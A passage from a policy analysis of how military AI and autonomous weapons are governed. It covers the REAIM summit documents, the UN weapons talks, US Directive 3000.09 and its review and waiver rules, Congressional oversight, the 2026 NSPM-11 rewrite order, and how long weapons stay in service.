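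American interest seems to have faded. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still gave the total of endorsing states from November 2024, two months before President Biden left office, and in February 2026 the United States declined to endorse the latest REAIM document. Neither amounts to withdrawal from the Declaration. But the Declaration has no exit rule, so a government that has stopped caring about its pledge need not say so, and its partners may be unable to tell when the pledge lapsed.

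### The three REAIM documents

The REAIM summits bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a Call to Action whose signatories undertook to continue a global dialogue. It invited states to develop national frameworks and principles, so a state with no policy could sign in good faith. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported that signatories also said they would use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security.

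The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it as a set of principles on compliance with international law, meaningful human control and accountability. SIPRI notes that it also refers to nuclear weapons.

The third document, the REAIM *Pathways to Action*, came out of the A Coruña summit in February 2026. It does not mention nuclear weapons, although the 2024 REAIM document did. The subject was also removed from the Declaration between February and November 2023. But the Pathways cover weapons in service in more detail than the Declaration does.

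Paragraph 9 of the Pathways extends responsible design from the earliest planning to "monitoring and decommissioning". The Declaration covers entire life cycles but never mentions taking a system out of service, which is the most final form of revision. However, the Pathways set no condition that would require decommissioning, such as an error rate above which a weapon must be withdrawn.

Under paragraph 14, states should "consider" assessing a system's risks before deploying it, and should regularly update those assessments as the system, its surroundings and the threats evolve. This describes the problem well, since a drone that was safe over open steppe may be dangerous over a town. But a state that considers an assessment and decides against it has still followed the recommendation.

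Paragraph 15 links each system to the uses its developers have tested and validated it for, and makes testing requirements part of procurement. This is probably the most practical provision in the document, because a buyer can write it into a contract before delivery.

Paragraph 18 uses the firmest verb. Under it, states "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", with mechanisms for reporting incidents. An investigator would need these records to work out why a networked targeting system put a particular building on its list. The paragraph does not specify who receives the incident reports, and an army could keep all of them secret.

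Paragraph 23 comes closest to letting other states see anything. It covers confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce mistrust, such as sharing policies on legal weapons reviews, holding joint exercises and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. Governments would also explore visits to facilities, "where feasible and consistent with national security". All of this would be voluntary and "as appropriate". A visit to a research centre might make a rival less suspicious, but it would reveal little about the settings in a drone's software.

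Despite their detail, the Pathways contain no provision for stopping a deployed system. "Loss of control" appears as a risk in their first paragraph, but nothing later corresponds to the Declaration's measure on disengaging and deactivating systems. The Pathways are therefore weaker than the Declaration on keeping weapons governable, though stronger on keeping them revisable. A state would have to endorse both documents to cover the five abilities even loosely.

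All these recommendations follow an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", so they are addressed to companies and universities as much as to defence ministries.

### Who endorsed the REAIM documents

Support has fallen as the documents have become more specific. Fifty-seven governments, including China and the United States, backed the Call to Action, according to the note in the American Journal of International Law. Russia was not invited, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not sign. More than 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Neither country endorsed the Pathways.

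When the A Coruña summit closed, 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed the declaration, Reuters reported in Dawn. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. Ukraine endorsed the document while using thousands of AI-guided munitions in a war. Turkey, South Korea and three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, also endorsed it. India, Israel and Russia are not on the list.

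Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, explained the reluctance as a "prisoner's dilemma", like that of the two states with abort links. He told Reuters that governments want responsible limits but don't want to hold themselves back when Russia and China are moving fast. This is an odd reason to refuse the Pathways, a document with no legal force and no inspectors, because a government that expected no consequences for ignoring it would lose nothing by signing. Either some governments expect a signature to constrain them a little, through their own lawyers, legislators or allies, or they refused for other reasons.

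RSIS offers several other reasons. The summit took place months late, and momentum faded in the meantime. Relations between the United States and China had worsened, and the United States was also at odds with Europe over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. RSIS rejects the idea that states had shifted their attention to resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly, because the Netherlands and South Korea, the co-chairs of REAIM, sponsored those resolutions.

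China refused to endorse the declaration without rejecting the general idea. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, set out a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the summit, according to a foreign ministry readout described in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. If both powers are willing to speak in favour of human control in general, their refusal to endorse a particular text probably has more to do with diplomacy than with weapons.

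The signatories also left out much of what their own advisers had recommended. The Global Commission (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the first summit, made five core recommendations in its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025). According to RSIS, the Pathways include two: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They omit the other three: a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

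RSIS finds none of the omissions surprising. Nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals, and all of them either voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. New bodies also cost money. The lack of a permanent mechanism may hurt the pledges' credibility most, since a standing body could at least have asked governments each year what they had done. The A Coruña summit ended with no announcement of a fourth summit.

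### How the texts do on the four tests

Neither the Declaration nor the Pathways does well on the four tests for a credible pledge.

| Test | Political Declaration | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Weak. Its life-cycle testing and defined uses come closest to a checkable rule | Weak to moderate. Audit trails and tested use cases are concrete, but much of the rest is optional |
| Visible to others | Very weak. States choose what to publish | Weak. Sharing and visits are voluntary |
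| Penalty | None in the text, only embarrassment | None in the text, only embarrassment |
| Durable | Weak. No end date, but no obstacle to leaving quietly | Weak, and the future of the summits is uncertain |

In the worked model, a state that breaks such a pledge has almost no chance of being detected and faces only a small penalty, so the pledge would deter it only when it has little to gain from breaking it. Vague wording makes detection even less likely, because a critic who discovers a missing abort link must still show that the link was an "appropriate" safeguard.

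Because of the word "appropriate", neither document needs an escape clause. An army that loses its drones to jamming can decide that a permanent radio link is no longer appropriate and remove it without invoking an exception, filing a report or, by its own reading, breaking a promise. It also avoids the consequences that governments face when they use an escape clause in a trade agreement.

These scores measure only whether the documents can hold a state to a promise it would like to break, not whether they help a state that wants to keep control of its weapons but lacks the skills to do so.

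### The case for soft norms

American officials stressed that second purpose. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense after the 2024 plenary that the Declaration must be more than "a piece of paper", and that the aim was to build states' ability to meet its standards. The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's methods, including an online toolkit for testing and documenting AI systems. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, reported "incredibly positive feedback" from allies. These accounts are evidence of demand for help, but they come from people with a stake in the programme and predate any results.

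A non-binding text can also cover more systems. The Declaration includes software that recommends targets, which the UN talks on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" may leave out. States in those talks have spent years on the definition alone. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe disputes over whether to keep the word "lethal" and whether the definition should require a weapon to identify its targets or only to select and engage them. India, Japan and Singapore worry that without "identify" the definition would include ordinary guided missiles. A political declaration can avoid such disputes because nobody will face a legal claim over what it covers.

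Non-binding rules are also easier to revise. That suits a technology that changes every few months and governments that believe existing law is already adequate. Steene and Jenks present the Declaration as only a first step, from which stronger norms may develop as armies learn from one another.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty don't think there is time for norms to develop slowly. In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Many states favour this two-tier structure. Unlike a breach of the Declaration, a breach of such a treaty would have legal consequences.

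Some campaigners go further and regard non-binding texts as harmful. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts to reach a treaty. The charge is partly convincing against Washington, which opposes a binding agreement and can point to the Declaration as an alternative. It is less convincing against the other endorsers. Austria runs the Declaration's oversight group and also sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Of the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, 22 later endorsed the Pathways to Action. Their joint statement did not specify that the instrument should be binding, but these governments clearly saw no conflict between negotiating it and endorsing a non-binding text.

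The best argument for soft pledges was that the major powers would accept them, as China and the United States did when they signed the Call to Action in 2023. Neither would sign the Pathways, so supporters of a treaty can now reply that weak wording doesn't get the major powers to join either.

But a treaty would not automatically do well on the four tests. The phrase with the most support in the UN talks is "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states agree that how much control the law requires depends on the circumstances. Compliance with that standard would be about as hard to check as compliance with "appropriate safeguards". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States treats it as useful guidance on how to comply with those laws. India and Israel have questioned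 whether the phrase would mean control during design, deployment and use alike. The answer would determine how far it covers weapons already in the field.

A legally binding treaty would strengthen the penalty for breaking the promise and would probably make the promise last longer. It would make the promise specific and visible only if the negotiators wrote it that way, for example by requiring an abort receiver that an inspector could find. States could already put such a requirement in a political declaration.

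### What the UN talks have produced

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where each of the 128 parties has a veto. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked through successive drafts of a shared text.

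It adopted a report in September 2026. Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, described it as an agreement among 130 states and a first success. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, considered it heavily watered down. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

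The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and a clear majority backed a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign's own count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was more than three-quarters of the number of parties.

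Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the proposal. In Løvold's account, supporters then made concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

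The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026), by contrast, regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

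The two mandates give a little support to each view. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now have to produce the instrument itself, which is progress. But the instrument's legal status is still open, the new mandate omits the promised prohibitions, and Russia and the United States each keep a veto at every later stage.

States that want binding rules sooner could take the subject to the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Before the review conference, Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the Geneva forum, and they expected the appeal of the alternatives to depend on whether states there could agree on a way forward. Løvold now argues that serious states must go elsewhere. States that did so could write stricter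 rules, but Russia and the United States have just avoided much weaker ones during a week of talks in Geneva, and the stricter rules would bind only the countries that joined.

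## The American review rule: Directive 3000.09 and its changes

The United States has had a written rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, two years before the UN talks in Geneva began. The directive is far more specific than the Political Declaration or the Pathways because it names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check first. But it binds only the US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it.

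Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive was meant to make failures leading to "unintended engagements" rarer and less serious. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### Which weapons the directive covers

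The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It exempts mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms, cyber tools, and systems that are not weapons. A program that spread through an enemy's computers and picked its own targets would therefore need no review under the directive, however much damage it did.

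Suppose the army wants a loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars. It searches a 20-by-20-kilometre area for up to 40 minutes, compares its camera images with stored images of one model of radar truck, and dives when it finds a match. An operator can watch and abort while the radio link lasts, but the munition continues its mission if jamming cuts the link.

Under the directive's definitions, this weapon is autonomous, even though a person chose the model of truck it attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, and neither would a model of radar truck. The operator's abort button doesn't change the classification, because a weapon that can attack without further input is autonomous even if someone can override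 it.

A small design change would make the munition semi-autonomous. The operator would have to mark one radar battery on a satellite image, and the munition could attack nothing else. It would still need testing and a legal review, but not approval from top officials.

### Human judgment and acceptable failure

Every covered weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment over the radar hunter before launch by deciding where to draw the box and assessing whether civilians are likely to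 be inside it.

People inside the Pentagon have misread this rule. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong".

The misreading was still around in June 2026, when a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A person "in the loop" usually means someone who selects the targets, and a person "on the loop" means someone who can stop the weapon. Once jamming has cut the radar hunter's link, nobody can do either, yet the directive still lets the Pentagon approve it. The official may have been using the phrase loosely, but a foreign government that took the statement literally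 would expect a stricter rule than the one in the 2023 text.

The directive is stricter about limits. A weapon that cannot stay within them must stop or ask for input, so once the 40 minutes are up and the link is lost, the radar hunter may not attack a truck it has just found.

The directive also openly accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not require reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. That is a reasonable position for an army, but it lets the people who want to use the weapon decide what rate of mistaken attacks is acceptable.

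### Testing before and after fielding

Engineers must verify that a weapon's hardware and software work as designed. Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour.

After a weapon passes its first operational tests, the directive requires enough testing of any further change to show that critical safety features "have not been degraded". The Political Declaration uses the same words, but the directive also sets out a method. Testers describe the weapon as a set of operating states, which for the radar hunter might be searching, tracking and diving, and list the possible transitions between them in a table. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may require repeating the operational tests on the whole weapon.

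An update might let the munition go straight from searching to diving. This would add no new operating states, but it would remove a few seconds of tracking in which the operator might have noticed a mistake. The method is designed to catch such changes.

The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one example of what could change a weapon's operating state. A munition that adjusted its own recognition software between flights would need testing again, even if no engineer had changed it.

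Much of the retesting depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who decides what data the services collect after fielding and directs the tests of new operating states. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. A cut of that size could weaken retesting more than any edit to the directive. Because the directive's wording would stay the same, the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress of a policy change.

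### Two senior reviews and a waiver

The radar-hunting weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Two officials must approve it at both stages.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
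| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the weapon, training and procedures have confirmed it |
| Limits and failures | The weapon will stop or ask if it cannot stay within its limits, and the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards against failure are in place, and so is a way to monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions |
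| Correction | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix faults |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

All three must agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. A working group advises them, with members from the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing and technical offices.

The first review comes fairly late. For a major programme, formal development begins at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, after the early work on the technology. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that laboratory work was not covered. The definition of fielding is stricter and includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the army would still need the second review if it sent a few hundred of its radar hunters to a war as an experiment.

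Some autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. The main exemption covers systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. A ship's gun that shoots down a swarm of incoming drones would qualify. Jammers and other systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are also exempt. The radar hunter attacks rather than defends, so neither exemption applies to it.

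In a case of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive them. The waiver covers only those reviews, so the rules on design, testing and legal review still apply. But no top official would then have to confirm that the munition has a working monitoring system or that engineers can correct it quickly, the two checks that do most to keep a weapon revisable.

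The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The deputy secretary grants waivers and also approves the directive itself, as deputy secretaries did in 2012 and 2023. A deputy secretary who found the waiver too awkward to use could instead ask colleagues to draft a looser rule.

### Changing the munition's software

Suppose the radar hunter passes both reviews and enters service. A later version needs new senior reviews if it differs enough from the approved one to fall outside the earlier approval. Under the directive, the differences that count are those in algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets and expected enemy countermeasures.

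| Change to the radar hunter | New tests | New senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a camera fault, with the same targets | Yes | No |
| Retrain the recognition software on combat footage | Yes, including any new operating state | Only if the algorithm now differs substantially |
| Add lorries that carry missiles to the target list | Yes | Probably both |
| Use it over cities instead of open country | Yes | Probably both |
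| Remove the link that lets the operator abort | Yes | Unclear |

The last row matters most for keeping the weapon governable. Operator controls are not on the list of differences. A careful official would still send the change for review, arguing that the enemy's jamming was a new countermeasure or that the original approval had assumed a working link. A less careful one could call the change minor because the munition could always fly on without its link.

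The military service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether an update stays within an earlier approval, because it submits weapons for review. The working group will advise if the service asks. Officials have to document a decision that a weapon falls under one of the exemptions, such as the one for defending ships, but the directive doesn't require them to document a decision that an update stays within an earlier approval. If the army updated its munition every month, each change could be small and defensible, yet after two years the weapon could be very different from the one the three officials approved.

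The directive does close one loophole. If an army buys a semi-autonomous munition without senior review and later unlocks an autonomous mode with a software update, the directive treats the unlocked version as a new autonomous weapon that needs both reviews.

### The record of reviews

Very little is known about how the Pentagon has used this procedure. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, officials said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to Breaking Defense.

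This may be because the services built no weapons that needed a review. Officers who shared Colonel Pelini's belief may also have thought such weapons were banned, or may have designed weapons to avoid a process they expected to be slow. In either case, the rule would have held the services back more than intended. Some weapons may also have received waivers, in which case they would not have been "required" to undergo review.

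Secrecy has increased since then. In October 2023, nine months after the update, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, were being or would be reviewed. A month later, Bajak's *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023) suggested that the new drone programme might soon force decisions on lethal autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

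The silence has a sound military reason, since an enemy could use a list of weapons under review to prepare for them. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon that a service wanted. A refusal would be the best evidence that the directive changes what the military does. Without one, the rule may be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it requires little that the services would not have done anyway.

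### Human Rights Watch and the drafters

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, acknowledged that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies and processes for these weapons. But it called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, and found that the 2023 text did not radically change the original.

The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which worked on the same review, objected that the directive applies only to the Defense Department. The United States had no government-wide policy, so an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon with its own armed drones would not have to follow the directive. The clinic also noted that countries developing these weapons have consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding instrument.

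The drafters did not dispute that little had changed. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive laid out requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon. The year before, according to Breaking Defense, he had said the fundamental approach remained sound. Another official, quoted by the Pentagon manufacturing programme DoD ManTech, said the update clarified which weapons needed the extra review.

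The 2023 changes were modest. For example, the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 version dropped the word "human". The new text defines an operator as a person, so the edit was not a step towards machines supervising machines.

Clarifying the rule had some value. The legal affairs site Lawfare agreed that the substance was much the same, but welcomed the clarity about which systems need more scrutiny. A colonel who knows that a weapon is allowed, subject to review, is more likely to submit it. But clarity also makes these weapons easier to build, and critics can fairly say that the update removed a misunderstanding that had been slowing development.

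The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the rule is for. Human Rights Watch wants some weapons ruled out, while Horowitz wants weapons that work as commanders intend. Testing will not satisfy a critic who thinks a machine should never choose a human target. The directive does quite well on paper on the narrower question of whether fielded weapons stay governable and revisable. Its weak points are the discretion it leaves to the services and the lack of any outside check.

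### What Congress has added

The Defense Department still controls the directive, but since 2023 Congress has used its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, to require more information about it. The Congressional Research Service lists three such provisions.

Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and giving the reasons for it. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a comprehensive annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. It also adds legal reviews to the annual report, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

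Together these provisions make it harder to drop a safeguard in secret. Suppose the army obtained a waiver for the radar hunter in the first week of a war. The committees would learn about it within a month and could hold a hearing or cut the munition's budget the following year. In the worked model, this raises the chance of detection only for an American audience, because foreign governments have no right to see the notices or the annual report.

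The timing of these reporting requirements limits their effect. The Pentagon can change the directive or grant a waiver before reporting it, and a month's delay is long in a war in which forces may fire thousands of munitions every week. The yearly reports also end in 2029, when weapons approved today will still be fairly new.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump tested how binding the directive is when he signed the memorandum known as NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum also rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI and national security, and its associated guidance. It did not cancel Directive 3000.09, so the 2023 version stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

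The White House memorandum gives the Pentagon two aims that may conflict. The update must fit a policy of adopting AI faster and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also a policy that all AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could therefore cite the memorandum to argue either that senior review is an unnecessary barrier or that it is the best guarantee of control.

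The memorandum's omissions may matter more. It mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors show little regard for it, and repeatedly stresses the chain of command without ever using the directive's phrase about human judgment. Its definition of controllability requires corrective action only "as needed" and does not say who must take it or how quickly. A munition that keeps flying without a communications link could arguably count as controllable if engineers examined the results afterwards and corrected the next batch.

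The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents control of fielded systems as one of the memorandum's main purposes. This includes keeping control away from suppliers such as Anthropic. Besides barring suppliers from being able to disable systems, the memorandum told agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may make exceptions, but each must have a set duration of at most a year, and the agency's head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no such time limit on waivers that let autonomous weapons skip senior reviews.

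According to Senator Gallego's office, he wrote to Hegseth asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an adversary might provoke an incident with an autonomous weapon to turn American allies against hosting US forces. Allies can withdraw the bases and overflight rights they grant the United States. That would be a more serious penalty than embarrassment, and few other governments could impose it.

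The new directive was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. Searches of news coverage up to early December, three months after the deadline, found no sign of it. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without publicising it. The memorandum does not require publication, and it separately ordered a classified annex for sensitive matters. If the Pentagon did change the directive in September, it should have reported the changes to the defence committees by early October under section 251.

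Outsiders cannot yet tell what the rewrite changed, which gives foreign governments a reason to discount the promise. The 2023 directive was public, and any embassy could read it. But in December 2026, an embassy checking whether American munitions must still stop or request operator input when they exceed their limits would have to rely on a text that the president had ordered replaced.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for drones and robots should reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

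### The attempt to put the rule into law

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, responded in June 2026 with bills of their own. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced one, and Senator Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The most influential bill came from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the armed services committee and the defence appropriations subcommittee.

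Reed and Coons introduced their bill on 8 June. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year. Liang reports that the Republican majority had accepted most of the bill into the draft, along with substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam proposal. The draft would write the existing review process into law, so the deputy secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

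The draft is also more specific than the directive about control. It would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe mechanism for manual control. Weapons would also have to supply adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help an investigator work out why the radar hunter dived on a farm lorry. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as aviation authorities do for aircraft.

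The draft is less clear about a munition with a jammed link. Lawyers could read the supervision requirement as a rule about equipment, which the radar hunter meets by carrying a radio, or as a rule about use, which it breaks as soon as the link is lost. The second reading would rule out much of what makes such weapons attractive, and the Pentagon would surely resist it. The draft also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS observed, does not spell out what that judgment would look like.

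The committee was firmer on nuclear weapons. Its text would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, although it left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. If enacted, the prohibition would restore something close to the promise removed from the Political Declaration during 2023, but only for the United States.

When NOTUS reported on the bill in June, it had passed a committee vote but had not reached the Senate floor, where senators could still amend it. They could also trade provisions away in talks with the House. The matter seems to have remained open well into the autumn. The same draft called for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Vincent quotes a Pentagon memo of 30 November that makes plans in case Congress does not pass the legislation for one. The provisions on human control bind nobody until a final act contains them, but they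 are evidence that Republicans and Democrats on one committee could agree on a text.

### The case for yearly review, and against it

The Department of Defense must reissue its directives within set periods, and it gave this duty as one reason for the 2023 update. Horowitz described a ten-year rule to Breaking Defense. NSPM-11 shortens the cycle from about ten years to one.

There is a good case for yearly review. Between the first directive and the second, software became able to recognise objects in video well enough to guide a cheap drone, but the definitions barely changed. When rules lag behind the technology, officers apply for waivers or decide that the rule was never meant for their system, as they can with targeting software that is not formally a weapon. A yearly review lets the Pentagon extend the rule to such cases and tighten a test after an accident. It also strengthens section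 251, since every change comes with a notice to Congress and a written reason. If successive administrations reviewed the stop-or-ask rule each year and kept it, especially during a war, other governments would have better grounds for trusting it than if it had been neglected for ten years.

But each review is also an opportunity to remove something. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of dropping a particular safeguard at any review. With one review in ten years, the safeguard has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the decade. With ten reviews, its chance falls to about 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and the comparison slightly overstates the added risk of yearly review, because officials could always amend the directive between reviews. But yearly review makes a safeguard easier to drop. Under the old cycle, someone who wanted to drop one had to reopen a settled policy and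 explain why, whereas now the policy is open every year and a deletion can pass as a routine update.

Gradual change is also harder to oppose. A single round of edits loosened the Political Declaration's safeguards, and the changes were easy to see because both versions were public. Five annual revisions could loosen a directive's safeguards just as much without any one revision being large enough to prompt a hearing.

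Some parts of the directive should probably be easier to change than others. Testing methods and technical standards should change often, and the Pentagon is the right body to change them. The duties to be able to stop a weapon, to keep records and to get approval from outside the service that wants the weapon should be much harder to remove. Horowitz suggested something similar to NOTUS, that Congress put the human role into law and leave the rest to the military, and the Senate committee's draft takes a similar approach. Putting the human role into law would give a second institution, Congress, a say over changes to it. Schelling's argument about third parties implies that this is worth more than a firmer promise from the same official.

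Definitions pose a problem because they have to change with the technology, but they also determine which weapons the safeguards cover. Tan considers disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap in the present rules. If a statute required senior review for every "autonomous weapon system" but let the Pentagon define the term, officials could exempt the radar hunter without any change to the statute, by reclassifying a model of truck as a specific target group at the next yearly review.

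## How fielded systems are changed, stopped and replaced over decades

In 1980 the US Navy first deployed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without an operator's input. The Navy still uses it as a ship's last defence. A promise to keep such a weapon governable and revisable must outlast the officials who made it and most of the weapon's original computers. Older automated weapons show how armed forces treat a system once they own it.

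### How long weapons stay in service

| | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | 1980 | Still in service | 46 years so far |
| Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its missiles | 1983 | Still in service | 43 years so far |
| Patriot air-defence system | Early 1980s | Still in service | More than 40 years so far |
| F-35 fighter | 2015 | 2088 (planned) | 73 years |
| First version of Directive 3000.09 | 2012 | 2023 | 10 years |
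| US presidential term | | | 4 years |
| Anthropic's Claude in Pentagon systems | March 2025 | About October 2026 | About 19 months |

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported when the F-35 is due to retire. A pilot flies the F-35 and decides when to shoot, but software merges the sensor data and identifies threats, so a software error could still get the wrong people killed. The aircraft's planned life covers about 18 presidential terms. If officials reviewed a safeguard every year from 2027 and had a 5 per cent chance of dropping it each time (a figure invented for illustration), the safeguard would have about a 4 per cent chance of lasting as long as the F-35.

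A weapon can change during a long service life. The US Navy designed Phalanx to shoot at missiles and aircraft. A version from around 2000 added a thermal camera and let crews fire at small boats. In 2005 the Army began using a land-based version in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells. Armed forces do revise fielded weapons, sometimes radically, but usually to make them more useful, and their record on correcting faults is weaker.

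### How a software fix reaches a weapon

In peacetime, a change to a weapon's software usually takes six steps:

1. A crew reports a fault, and the office that manages the weapon works out whether the cause is software, hardware or training.
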